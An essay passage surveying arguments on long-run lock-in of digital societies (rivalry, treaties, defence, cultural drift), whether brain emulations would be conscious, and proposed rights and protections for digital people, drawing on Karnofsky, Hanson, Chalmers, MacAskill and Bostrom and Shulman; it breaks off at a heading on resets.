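Even if nobody inside a virtual town can corrupt its program, an outsider could seize the hardware it runs on. How long the town would last therefore depends on whether technology makes lock-in possible, whether anyone would choose it, and whether the locked-in town could survive its rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly discuss what is possible. They say little about how likely people are to try, and they deal with rivals largely by assuming that one institution already dominates the world.

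### What would be possible

*AGI and Lock-in* judges it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, but claims fairly robust support only for a chance of at least 20 percent. Both estimates are of whether such stability is feasible, not whether it will happen. If the chance that it is feasible were 20 percent, and the chance that somebody would then achieve it were 10 percent, the chance of its happening would be 2 percent.

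The estimates come with three conditions:

- **A dominant institution.** Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.
- **Loyal workers.** The institution would need AI systems that reliably pursue its goals, and nobody yet knows how to build them. Finnveden and his co-authors think a world ruler would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban any AI that outperformed its own. Copies of loyal humans could do some of the work, but each copy would also care about its own happiness.
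- **No stronger aliens.** The best models the authors know of put first contact billions of years away.

They worry less about natural disasters. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving them for another million years. A digital society should do better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by blocking sunlight for years, and computers could run on nuclear power.

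To stay in charge, the institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a competing power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and his co-authors are least sure about hacking, since a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world.

### How rivals change a society

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky reports Hanson's objection that a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside. Better technology removes many causes of change, but it gives weapons to both sides. Digital societies would still fight each other or negotiate under the threat of war.

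Rivals have ended or changed many societies that wanted to stay as they were. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A sealed virtual town could hide the outside world from its inhabitants, but it would still need to defend its power supply.

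Rulers who prevent change by banning research are especially vulnerable to rivals. If a neighbour's economy grows 2 percent a year faster than theirs, its size relative to theirs will increase about 1,000-fold in 350 years. A completely stagnant society could therefore plausibly last a million years only if it had no serious rivals.

Karnofsky thinks rivalry might end if one power pulls too far ahead for anyone to challenge it, if the major powers divide the galaxy between them, or if space settlements prove easier to defend than to attack.

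### Whether the first developer would take the lead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Shulman argued about whether the first developer of brain emulations could take over the world. Hanson expected a close race, with dozens of groups trying once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways to build an emulation, so he thought competitors could copy the one that worked and the winner would be at most about a year ahead. The winner would then need thousands of small improvements to make its emulations cheap, and he expected many of these to leak.

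Hanson compared this with the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything.

But emulations, unlike a mouse, can do research themselves. Shulman described the progress of an emulation project with this equation:

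s' = h × e(s)

Here s is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research, and s' is how fast it grows. The project has h units of hardware, each of which can run e researchers. Suppose e doubles whenever knowledge doubles. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as often. A government that took over the project and gave it the country's server farms could speed it up enormously. Shulman suggested that the government would copy only loyal experts and regularly reset the copies to saved states, so they would keep its secrets.

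Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also argued that research by a firm's own emulations isn't cheap, because the firm gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Shulman replied that renting them out would risk giving away the design, so the firm would gain more by improving the design in secret first.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about war. Hanson compared Shulman's reasoning to paranoia and warned that countries that expect total war may cause one. Shulman said peace was possible but would require either trust in the leading developer or treaties with inspections, and he preferred the treaties.

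How much a lead matters depends on how fast both sides grow. The next table assumes that the follower repeats the leader's growth exactly, but one month or one year later.

| Growth on both sides | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.2% | 3% |
| 30% a year | 2% | 30% |
| Doubling every year | 6% | Twice as large |
| Doubling every month | Twice as large | About 4,000 times as large |

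If emulation economies double every month, as Hanson forecasts, a one-year lead would be overwhelming. He can expect a balanced outcome only if leaks and trade let rivals catch up within weeks. If the economies grew 30 percent a year instead, the same lead would matter much less. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

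The first emulations would also be too expensive for Shulman's scenario. If each needs 20,000 chips, the world's expected stock of 40 million could run only 2,000 of them, but he imagines millions. His scenario starts later, when an emulation costs less than a skilled worker. Costs would first have to fall about 200-fold, which would take 19 years if the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years. Rivals could use those years to build their own emulations. But better software could shorten the wait, and Hanson himself expects large early gains in efficiency.

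Recent work on AI is closer to Shulman's view. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because accelerating growth can turn even a small lead into a decisive one. The leader might not have to fight anyone. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, whoever claimed the solar system's unowned resources might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and could outgrow everyone else.

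### Treaties that last

If nobody pulls ahead, the major powers might agree to share. But a country can break its promises once it is stronger. Suppose two countries both think one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the disputed territory, but it might then use the territory to demand the rest.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. Copies of officials whom both sides trust might do the same job.

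Assadi doubts that each side could be sure the other hadn't tampered with the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that looked harmless but secretly cheated when checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. Such checks are meant to ensure that a country gets credit only for warheads it has actually dismantled. The winning program could accept an object as a warhead even if it contained very little nuclear material. A treaty meant to last a billion years would have to be free of such tricks from the start, or include a way to fix them that neither side could abuse.

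### Defending a star system

Karnofsky's remaining possibility is that space settlements might be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them. Each society could then ignore its competitors. Assadi compares this to the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where people could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships to reach them.

If star systems are this easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill therefore thinks that how they are allocated would have permanent effects. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. The race to claim them might also be short, since he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light.

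Nobody knows whether the most advanced weapons would favour defenders. Castles and trenches favoured them until attackers found ways around them. The expansion of the universe may eventually protect defenders, because it should make travel between most galaxies impossible in about 150 billion years. Until then, a settlement that nobody can invade could still receive messages, and its inhabitants might find them persuasive.

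Strong defences would protect open societies as well as dictatorships. They would make lock-in possible in each territory but wouldn't determine how many societies would choose it.

### When competition decides

If rivalry never ended, the result would be what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Similarly, the digital people who worked hardest and copied themselves most might replace everyone else.

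He thinks a world government, strong agreements between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this. If competition always wins when all three are missing, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these probabilities is 50 percent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent. To bring that minimum below 1 percent, each safeguard would have to be about 79 percent likely even after the previous ones had failed. The true chance could be much higher, because a world government might allow harmful competition or collapse. Assadi notes that even a million-year world government would last for only a tiny part of the time Earth has left.

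These safeguards closely match the three ways Karnofsky thinks rivalry could end. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that rulers could lock in whatever they liked, but it doesn't imply that the future would stay open, because rivalry might keep favouring the same kind of hard-working, aggressive people.

### Whether digital cultures would drift

Societies can also change without outside pressure. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that cultures now change their norms quickly while facing little competition that would weed out harmful changes. A person can't easily try out a new norm alone, so bad norms disappear mainly when the cultures that hold them fail. He thinks this "cultural drift" is already lowering birth rates.

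Hanson sees no reason to expect the culture of digital minds modelled on ours to drift at a very different rate from our own, relative to economic growth. If their economy doubled every three months instead of every 15 years, a century could bring as much cultural change as 6,000 years do at today's pace. But competition between digital cultures would be much fiercer, because people who earn barely enough to keep running have little to spare for mistakes. He is less sure whether cultures would be more varied. Cheap communication would make them more alike, but different groups might adapt to digital life in different ways.

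This forecast assumes that nobody is deliberately holding the digital minds fixed. A controller could slow the drift with fresh copies and resets, and Forethought describes two further methods. Rulers could design new citizens to approve of them, and would then not need to spy on those citizens. People could also edit their own minds. A religious believer might make herself permanently certain of her faith, or make herself want to obey her teacher and to keep wanting to obey him. Using either method on a scanned brain would require knowing how the brain stores beliefs.

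Hanson accepts that drift could be stopped in principle. In another blog post, *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?*, he notes that English has changed much less since 1818, as dictionaries and formal grammar became established, than it did between 1611 and 1818. He thinks explicit systems of norms, enforced with surveillance and AI, could hold values in place far more firmly than sacred texts did. Such systems might decay, as he thinks laws and regulations do, but he says the main obstacle is that modern culture celebrates people who change its norms.

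The comparison with English only partly reassures a ruler who wants to preserve values, because people have used much the same grammar since 1818 to argue for very different values. Still, Hanson and Finnveden's group disagree more about what people would want than about what technology could do. The tools are also better at preventing drift than at protecting a society from competition. A ruler can restore her citizens' old values every morning, but if those values make them less productive, a neighbouring society may still overtake them.

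### Why people might choose lock-in

Some rulers would want lock-in for selfish reasons, but less selfish people might want parts of it too. Libertarians might try to protect individual freedom permanently, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and his co-authors think great wealth would make such projects more attractive, since a society could pay for stability while everyone still lived extremely well. They expect that getting the people involved to agree would be harder than finding the money.

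MacAskill calls reaching lock-in by stages "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a government secures its power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40. If the periods kept doubling, it would take 27 of them to pass a billion years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the government would have a 6 percent chance of surviving them all. If its risk of failure started at 10 percent but halved each period, that chance would be 81 percent. To be likely to last, the government therefore has to use each period to reduce its risk of failure as well as to extend its power.

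### The waiting argument

Karnofsky's argument that open societies keep getting chances to choose lock-in assumes that nobody ever leaves it. If the chance of choosing it is p per century, the chance that it has happened after n centuries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 percent, this gives 63 percent after 100 centuries. But suppose a locked-in society also has a chance q of opening up again each century. The probability that it is locked in after n centuries then becomes:

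p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)

Over a very long time, this approaches p/(p + q). The next table compares different chances of leaving and includes two cases in which people become less likely to choose lock-in.

| Chance of entering lock-in, per century | Chance of leaving, per century | Locked in after 100 centuries | Locked in after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 63% | Nearly 100% |
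| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | None | 5% | 15% |
| 1%, halving every century | None | 2% | 2% |

The argument depends heavily on lock-in being permanent. A regime with a 1 percent chance of ending each century would last 10,000 years on average, longer than any government in history. But if the chance of entering such a regime were also 1 percent per century, a civilisation would spend half its time open. A falling chance of entry has an even larger effect. If it starts at 1 percent and falls to half that in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, permanent lock-in is still certain eventually, but it takes about 10^30 centuries to become more likely than not.

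It is hard to say which row is most realistic. The chance of entry might fall as people learned to recognise the danger and passed laws against it, or rise as the tools got cheaper. Lock-in could also come sooner if digital people ran faster than humans. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 100 subjective centuries in ten calendar years. If the 1 percent chance applied to each subjective century, their chance of lock-in would reach 63 percent within that decade.

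The argument also assumes that civilisation is a single society. If there were thousands of independent societies, some would probably lock themselves in early, but the rest could stay open unless the locked-in ones conquered them.

### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky sorts the possible outcomes into three groups. Under "full discretionary lock-in", governments fix whatever features of society they choose. Under "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues, and the galaxy fills with ambitious, productive and aggressive beings who may do little except compete for resources. Under "true dynamism", society stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevent the other two outcomes.

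He suggests that if all three outcomes are equally likely today and events this century determine which one happens, this could be the most important century ever, even if the result is true dynamism. But if nobody protects openness, it could end in any later century, and that century would then matter just as much. People could secure openness this century only if they found a way to make it last, which would itself require some stability.

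Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in, though he considers it a serious possibility. He says his broader argument does not depend on lock-in. Even if nothing became permanent, he argues, this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He considers doubts about whether AI would transform the world quickly a more important weakness in his case.

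MacAskill also looks for "persistent path-dependence", which can occur even if society keeps changing. He means events that could easily have gone another way and that predictably affect how good the future is for much of civilisation's existence. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might matter permanently, even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by the founder of Formation Research, which studies lock-in, suggests that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and memorable.

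MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, weighted by their likelihood. For example, if the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, an event that changed the odds to 79 to 21 would reduce the variance by about a third. MacAskill's estimate is his own judgement, and it implies that much of the future's value would still be undecided in 2100.

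## Whether digital people would be conscious

The value of a future full of digital people depends partly on whether they feel anything. Suppose a digital copy of Ruth puts her hand on a virtual stove. Her simulated brain receives the signals a burn would produce, and she shouts and pulls her hand away. The burn hurts only if she is conscious; otherwise, the program has just produced the behaviour of someone in pain.

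No instrument detects consciousness, so philosophers rely heavily on thought experiments. Karnofsky uses two in the Cold Takes FAQ to argue that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious. In the replacement argument, he imagines swapping a person's neurons for electronic parts. In the parity argument, he compares a digital copy's reasons for believing she is conscious with the original's.

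### Replacing one neuron at a time

Karnofsky's version of the replacement argument closely follows Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of Ruth's brain, organised exactly like the original, has no experiences.
2. Engineers could turn her brain into that copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs.
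3. Her behaviour would never change, because every part would keep sending the same signals to the others.
4. Somewhere along the way, her experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
5. Sudden loss is implausible, because replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has such a jump.
6. Fading is implausible too, because a rational person would be badly wrong about her own experience and unable to notice.
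7. The silicon copy is therefore probably conscious.

Chalmers illustrates fading with Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only pale pink and feels the mildest twinge. Chalmers doesn't claim to prove that Joe is impossible, only that the possibility of Joe is a lot to accept in order to deny that silicon can be conscious.

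The philosopher John Searle was willing to accept something similar. He imagined a patient whose neurons are being replaced, who realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this horrified thought, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about the game.

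People with blindness denial do make mistakes like Joe's, since they insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works perfectly. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that consciousness depends solely on how a brain is organised. If it depends on biology instead, Joe's ability to observe his own experience has broken down.

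Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, avoids having to accept that Joe's case is possible. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and replacing neurons preserves the pattern while changing its material. Halfway through the replacement, it is unclear whether the thing in Joe's head still counts as a brain, just as it is unclear how many grains of sand make a heap. It is then equally unclear whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but clear that he has no other, so he never has a definite pale experience that he mistakes for a bright one. This reply works if there can be no definite answer to whether someone is in pain, which some people will find as hard to believe as Joe's case.

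Chalmers argues that a conscious silicon copy of a brain would see colours as the original does. He imagines a switch that swaps part of a person's brain for a silicon duplicate and back. If the silicon made red look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, and the person would notice no change. He considers this even less plausible than the case of Joe, whose experience fades without his noticing as silicon replaces his neurons.

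### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, rejects the assumption that behaviour would stay the same. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he argues that nothing made of a different material can be a perfect functional duplicate. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or slightly change which neurons fire together. Such differences would accumulate as engineers replaced more neurons, so Ruth would behave more and more differently, with no guarantee that her experience would stay the same.

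His earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, explains why neurons are hard to imitate. They change slightly with use and respond differently each time to the same stimulus. Small molecules such as nitric oxide also spread between neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells, and affect how connections change. A chip that only received and sent pulses would leave all this out.

Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so Ruth's brain might respond a little differently if the same moment happened twice. A chip whose responses stay within that variation does as well as the neuron reliably can. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a successful emulation, an error smaller than the brain's own noise, relies on the same idea. Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single responses is a mistake, because a neuron's history keeps changing how it works, and the effects add up over time.

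His objection weakens the argument without showing that the silicon copy would feel nothing. A fever also changes the timing of activity in Ruth's brain, and she usually remains conscious. Chalmers claims only that a system with the same detailed organisation would have the same experiences. That could be true even if nobody can build such a system in silicon, but then we would learn little from it about the digital people that engineers could build.

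Godfrey-Smith also thinks biology matters because brains do more than send signals from cell to cell. They also produce large-scale electrical rhythms, which he suspects are central to experience. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies paid more attention to it, and a fast rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

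This links the rhythms to attention, but a fly might pay attention without feeling anything. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights don't obviously alter human experience if these rhythms matter so much, which Godfrey-Smith calls a good question. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system could be conscious if its hardware physically produced similar patterns, but not if it only ran a program that modelled them on an ordinary computer.

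*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that beings made of other materials could be conscious, without relying on the thought experiment of replacing neurons. If the universe contains many other intelligent species, some probably have a very different chemistry from ours, and it would be a strange coincidence if only those built like us were conscious. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness requires human biochemistry. But the aliens would presumably be alive, so it is weaker evidence that computers could be conscious.

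### The copy's own reasons

The philosopher Robert Long examines Karnofsky's case in *Digital people*. He thinks Godfrey-Smith's objection seriously weakens the replacement argument but leaves room for simulation. A chip in Ruth's head has to work alongside living cells, whereas a simulation can include the cells, the blood flow and the diffusing molecules in as much detail as necessary. However, it is hard to imagine a gradual path from her brain to such a program, so Long relies on Karnofsky's parity argument instead:

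1. A detailed digital copy of Ruth reasons just as she does.
2. If someone shows the copy that she is digital, she still insists that she is conscious, as Ruth would in her place.
3. Ruth believes she is conscious because of how her brain processes information, and its material plays no part in this.
4. The copy processes information in the same way, so she has as much reason as Ruth to believe that she is conscious.
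5. Nobody can reasonably accept Ruth's belief and reject the copy's.

Long thinks this argument succeeds, because a successful simulation works just like the original, almost by definition.

The third premise is the weak one. Ruth might say she knows she is in pain because she feels it, not by reasoning. A copy that feels nothing lacks this evidence, even if she says the same words as Ruth. The copy would say them whether or not she was conscious, so they can't settle whether she is. Karnofsky could reply that Ruth's words also result from signals in her brain, and that if feelings played no part in causing them, her report would be no better than the copy's. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks experience has no effect on behaviour, but weaker against someone like Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that experience consists of physical activity that affects behaviour, and that a computer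 only models this activity.

Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In his view, called biological naturalism, consciousness is a biological process like digestion, which a program can describe but not carry out. The usual reply is that simulating some things does produce them. A simulated calculator really adds, for example. The disagreement is largely about whether experience is more like rain or more like addition, and neither argument settles that.

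The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a more specific reason to side with Searle, connecting experience with the brain's work of keeping the body alive. Ruth's digital copy could have a simulated heartbeat, but the computer running it has no metabolism to maintain. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls the claim that experience requires biological states the "biological requirement" and argues that it is especially important for deciding whether AI could be conscious. If the requirement holds, even a perfect emulation would not be conscious.

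### Whether the computer's wiring matters

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, allows for conscious machines but casts doubt on whether ordinary computers could be conscious. In this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, whatever program they run. If engineers replaced Ruth's neurons with chips connected in the same way, she might well stay conscious. But Karnofsky then imagines moving the digital neurons out of her head and into a computer simulation. An ordinary processor works through many simulated neurons in turn, and its circuits aren't connected as her neurons were. The theory therefore implies that the program might have little or no experience, even if it answered every email as she would.

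Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron in a brain with a tiny person who follows its rules, then letting these people take over each other's tasks until one person does everything and keeps written records of each neuron's state. He argues that if the records affect each other in the same pattern as the neurons did, the whole system has experiences, though the person keeping the records doesn't share them.

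A commenter on the forum post *How to resist the fading qualia argument* doubts that a digital copy would have the same pattern as a brain. Neurons affect each other directly, but the copy's records of them change only when a central worker updates them. The commenter considers this a reason for less confidence, not a decisive objection, which seems right. Engineers could address it by building computers with a separate physical part for each neuron. That would satisfy some critics, but not those who think consciousness requires life.

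### What philosophers believe

Karnofsky expected his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. In a footnote, he cited a survey in which 56.5 percent of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 27.1 percent rejected it. He thought the vast majority of the physicalists would agree that a detailed simulation of a human would be conscious.

A later survey, whose results came out after he wrote, allows a more direct check. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports answers collected in 2020. About a thousand philosophers answered each of the more specialised questions. The table combines those who accepted a view with those who leaned towards it.

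| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | 51.9% | 32.1% |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| Are some flies conscious? | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% |

These results only partly support Karnofsky. More philosophers accepted conscious future AI than rejected it, but they were a minority, because about a third did neither. If nine out of ten physicalists had accepted it, they alone would have made up 47 percent of all respondents. But the question didn't quite match his claim, because someone might think a perfect simulation would be conscious but doubt that anyone will ever build one.

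Physicalism was also a poor guide to these opinions. Physicalists can resist Karnofsky's conclusion by accepting Searle's biology-based view or another view, such as the identity theory, which holds that experiences are brain states. In the same survey, 13.3 percent accepted the identity theory. Only 33 percent accepted functionalism, which holds that mental states depend on what a system does, so it fits Karnofsky's arguments best. Chalmers, on the other hand, rejects physicalism but thinks simulations could be conscious.

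Users of the forecasting site Metaculus made a similar mistake. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked them to predict the share who would accept conscious future AI, and the 59 forecasters expected 52.7 percent. More recently, the site's users gave a 61 percent chance that Long will believe before 2030 that some AI is conscious, and a 57 percent chance that Chalmers will. Those forecasts are about the two philosophers' beliefs, and they don't mention emulations.

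### Whether the copy would be you

The survey question about uploading is about survival, not consciousness. Someone could think that Ruth would die if an emulation replaced her brain, and still think that the emulation would be conscious. On that view, the emulation would be a new person with memories of a childhood that only Ruth lived.

Philosophers were somewhat more optimistic about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter. In the 2020 survey, 35.2 percent thought she would survive and 40.1 percent thought she would die. The blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that people who expect to survive one procedure tend to expect to survive the other. Their answers about survival were only weakly related to whether they accepted conscious AI.

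Karnofsky says a digital copy of him would "sort of" be him, but he thinks the question doesn't matter much for his argument. An insurance firm can profit from a digital Ruth whether she is the original Ruth or a newcomer with the same skills. A ruler who cares mainly about her policies can likewise entrust them to a copy that shares her views.

Still, people's beliefs about identity would affect how willing they were to take part. Ruth might agree to a scan that destroys her brain if she expected to wake up in the computer, but refuse if she thought a stranger would wake up there. A ruler who wanted to live forever would have the same worry about her backups. If most people shared the survey's majority view, few healthy people might volunteer for the first scans. This would probably slow growth only briefly, since a few volunteers would be enough.

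### If digital people feel nothing

Unconscious digital people would be just as productive and powerful as conscious ones, so most of the argument about growth and stability would still hold. Since they would still believe they were conscious, they might demand the right to vote, and the political conflict would continue even if they were mistaken about being conscious.

If digital people were not conscious, the moral stakes would be lower, because copies that appeared to be in agony would not be suffering. If only beings with experiences can be wronged, deleting or resetting the copies would wrong nobody. People who didn't know whether the copies were conscious would still have to decide how to treat them.

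Firms might use the copies least likely to be conscious, because they would have little reason to pay for detail that the work doesn't require. Karnofsky notes that a program might reproduce a brain's inputs and outputs without enough detail for consciousness, though he guesses that it would have enough. Such a program could be far cheaper to run, since djbinder's detailed emulation needs about 14,000 times as much computing power as Carlsmith's estimate for matching what the brain can do.

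In one respect, unconscious copies would make the future worse. Suppose millions of people let scanners destroy their brains because they expected to continue as digital people. If the copies felt nothing, all those people would have died, but the copies would still tell their families that the procedure had gone well.

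## Rights and welfare of digital people

If digital people are conscious, whoever owns the computer they run on can harm them in ways that no employer or jailer can harm people today. Karnofsky imagines a world where the only rule is that the owner of a server may run anything on it, including copies of any person. He thinks people there might force copies to work, experiment on them, and publish them so that anyone with a server could do the same.

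Suppose a clinic scans Ruth's brain and a technician takes the file home. He runs it on his own server, in a simulated office that looks like hers. If her work is worth $100,000 a year and running her costs $10,000, each copy earns him $90,000 a year, at least until wages fall. He doesn't need to threaten her, because he can let her believe it is an ordinary Monday. If she finds out and refuses to work, he can reset her to Monday morning and tell her a more convincing story. He can also sell the file to a company that wants to test drugs on simulated brains. Once the file is online, Ruth can never get it back, because nobody knows how many computers hold it.

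Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that pirating digital people can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. It also hurts the copies who work legally, who make their living from the same skills. Digital populations would also be tempting targets in war, because a hacker who replaces one can keep the hardware and everything it produces, whereas an army that massacres a city destroys its economy.

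### Four protections and how to enforce them

In the scenario Cold Takes describes, farsighted regulators prevent this by making digital people legal persons instead of property. Only adults may have themselves scanned, and each new digital person starts with some money and a virtual home free of violence. Four other protections limit what the server company can do.

**A prepaid contract.** Someone must pay in advance to run each digital person until at least 100 years after the birth of the human she was copied from. If Ruth is scanned at 30, 70 years of running would cost about $375,000 upfront, assuming $10,000 a year and 2 percent interest. A regulator could easily check that a trust holds the money. But if the company ran Ruth at a thousandth of human speed, she would experience those 70 years as 26 days, so the contract must also guarantee subjective time. Another company must also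 be obliged to take her if the first goes bankrupt. These protections don't help a stolen copy of Ruth, because the regulator doesn't know she exists.

Full information requires a company to tell a digital person that she is digital and how to contact important people. But she can't confirm any of this from inside the simulation. If she phones the regulator, a dishonest owner can impersonate it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to reach her through equipment that the owner doesn't control.

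**Consent to changes.** The company may not significantly change Ruth's surroundings unless she agrees. But an owner who can copy her perfectly could find out in advance how to make her agree, by trying a thousand ways of asking on a thousand copies and then using one that worked. If each way had an independent one-in-200 chance of working, he would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that did. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such experiments could expose weaknesses shared by every copy of a person. For changes to the mind itself, they suggest letting an earlier saved version review the effects and veto the change. This would catch changes that leave Ruth unwilling to change back, provided the review takes place on a computer that doesn't belong to the owner.

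**The right to stop existing.** The company must stop running any digital person who asks. A dishonest owner could ignore Ruth's request or restore her to a state saved in the hour before she made it. Even an honest company would have to decide what to do with her saved states, because anyone who had them could start her again. Deleting them all would make her decision irreversible, even if she made it during a bad week. Pausing her for a month wouldn't give her time to reconsider, since she would wake in the same mood.

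All four protections depend on inspection. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to monitor any hardware that could run a digital mind, including private computers. They compare the service this would require to child protection. Their digital inspector would report only crimes and forget everything else, like the copied police officer who searches private files.

Abuse would be hardest to catch once digital minds could run fast on small machines. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes less than nine hours. An inspector who checked the machine at one random moment each month would have about a 1 percent chance of catching abuse that lasted a subjective year. Regulators would therefore need continuous records from the chips, and biological humans would lose privacy too. This monitoring could work well against careless companies long before it worked against a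 determined criminal.

The forum post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, comparing it to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that the Declaration no longer fits. The criticism is weaker for emulations, because they would start out with human needs, though even for them it is hard to say what counts as killing.

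### Is ending a copy a killing?

In his 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson expects short-lived copies to think of themselves as part of a longer-lived person, rather than as new creatures with horribly short lives, because this attitude helps them get along. He may be right about what they will believe, but a belief can spread because it is useful, even if it is false.

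The blog Nintil argues that even someone who accepts Hanson's view of personal identity has good reasons to reject his comparison between ending a copy and forgetting a party. One difference is that a forgetful guest still wakes up the next morning. When a copy of Ruth ends at noon, nobody who lived through the copy's morning wakes up, because the Ruth who carries on was somewhere else. Hanson's defenders can reply that only one morning's memories are lost, but the loss grows with time and is much greater for a copy who has spent ten years apart from Ruth and has married.

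Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such copies would have adult minds and could live for a very long time, yet would expect to live only briefly. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, the copies have a strong claim to more running time. A computer that spends a year running a series of copies of Ruth for an hour each ends 8,766 of them, whereas running one Ruth for the whole year ends nobody. The size of the loss depends greatly on whether we count it as thousands of deaths or as one year's memories in total.

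Hanson describes someone who makes a thousand working copies of herself every day, while one version relaxes and continues to the next day. If each copy works for eight hours and the relaxing version is awake for 16, work takes up 99.8 percent of their combined waking time. The surviving version nevertheless remembers a life of leisure, so asking her whether she is happy would not settle how well life goes for all the versions.

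A cautious law could let each copy decide, at the end of her task, whether her employer must keep her final state. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final states of advanced AI systems so that someone can revive them later, and suggest spending around 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. For a copy who costs $10,000 a year to run, that is about a tenth of a cent per hour. This is too little to store a whole brain state, but it might be enough to store the small changes made by an hour's work.

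### Does a reset harm the person?

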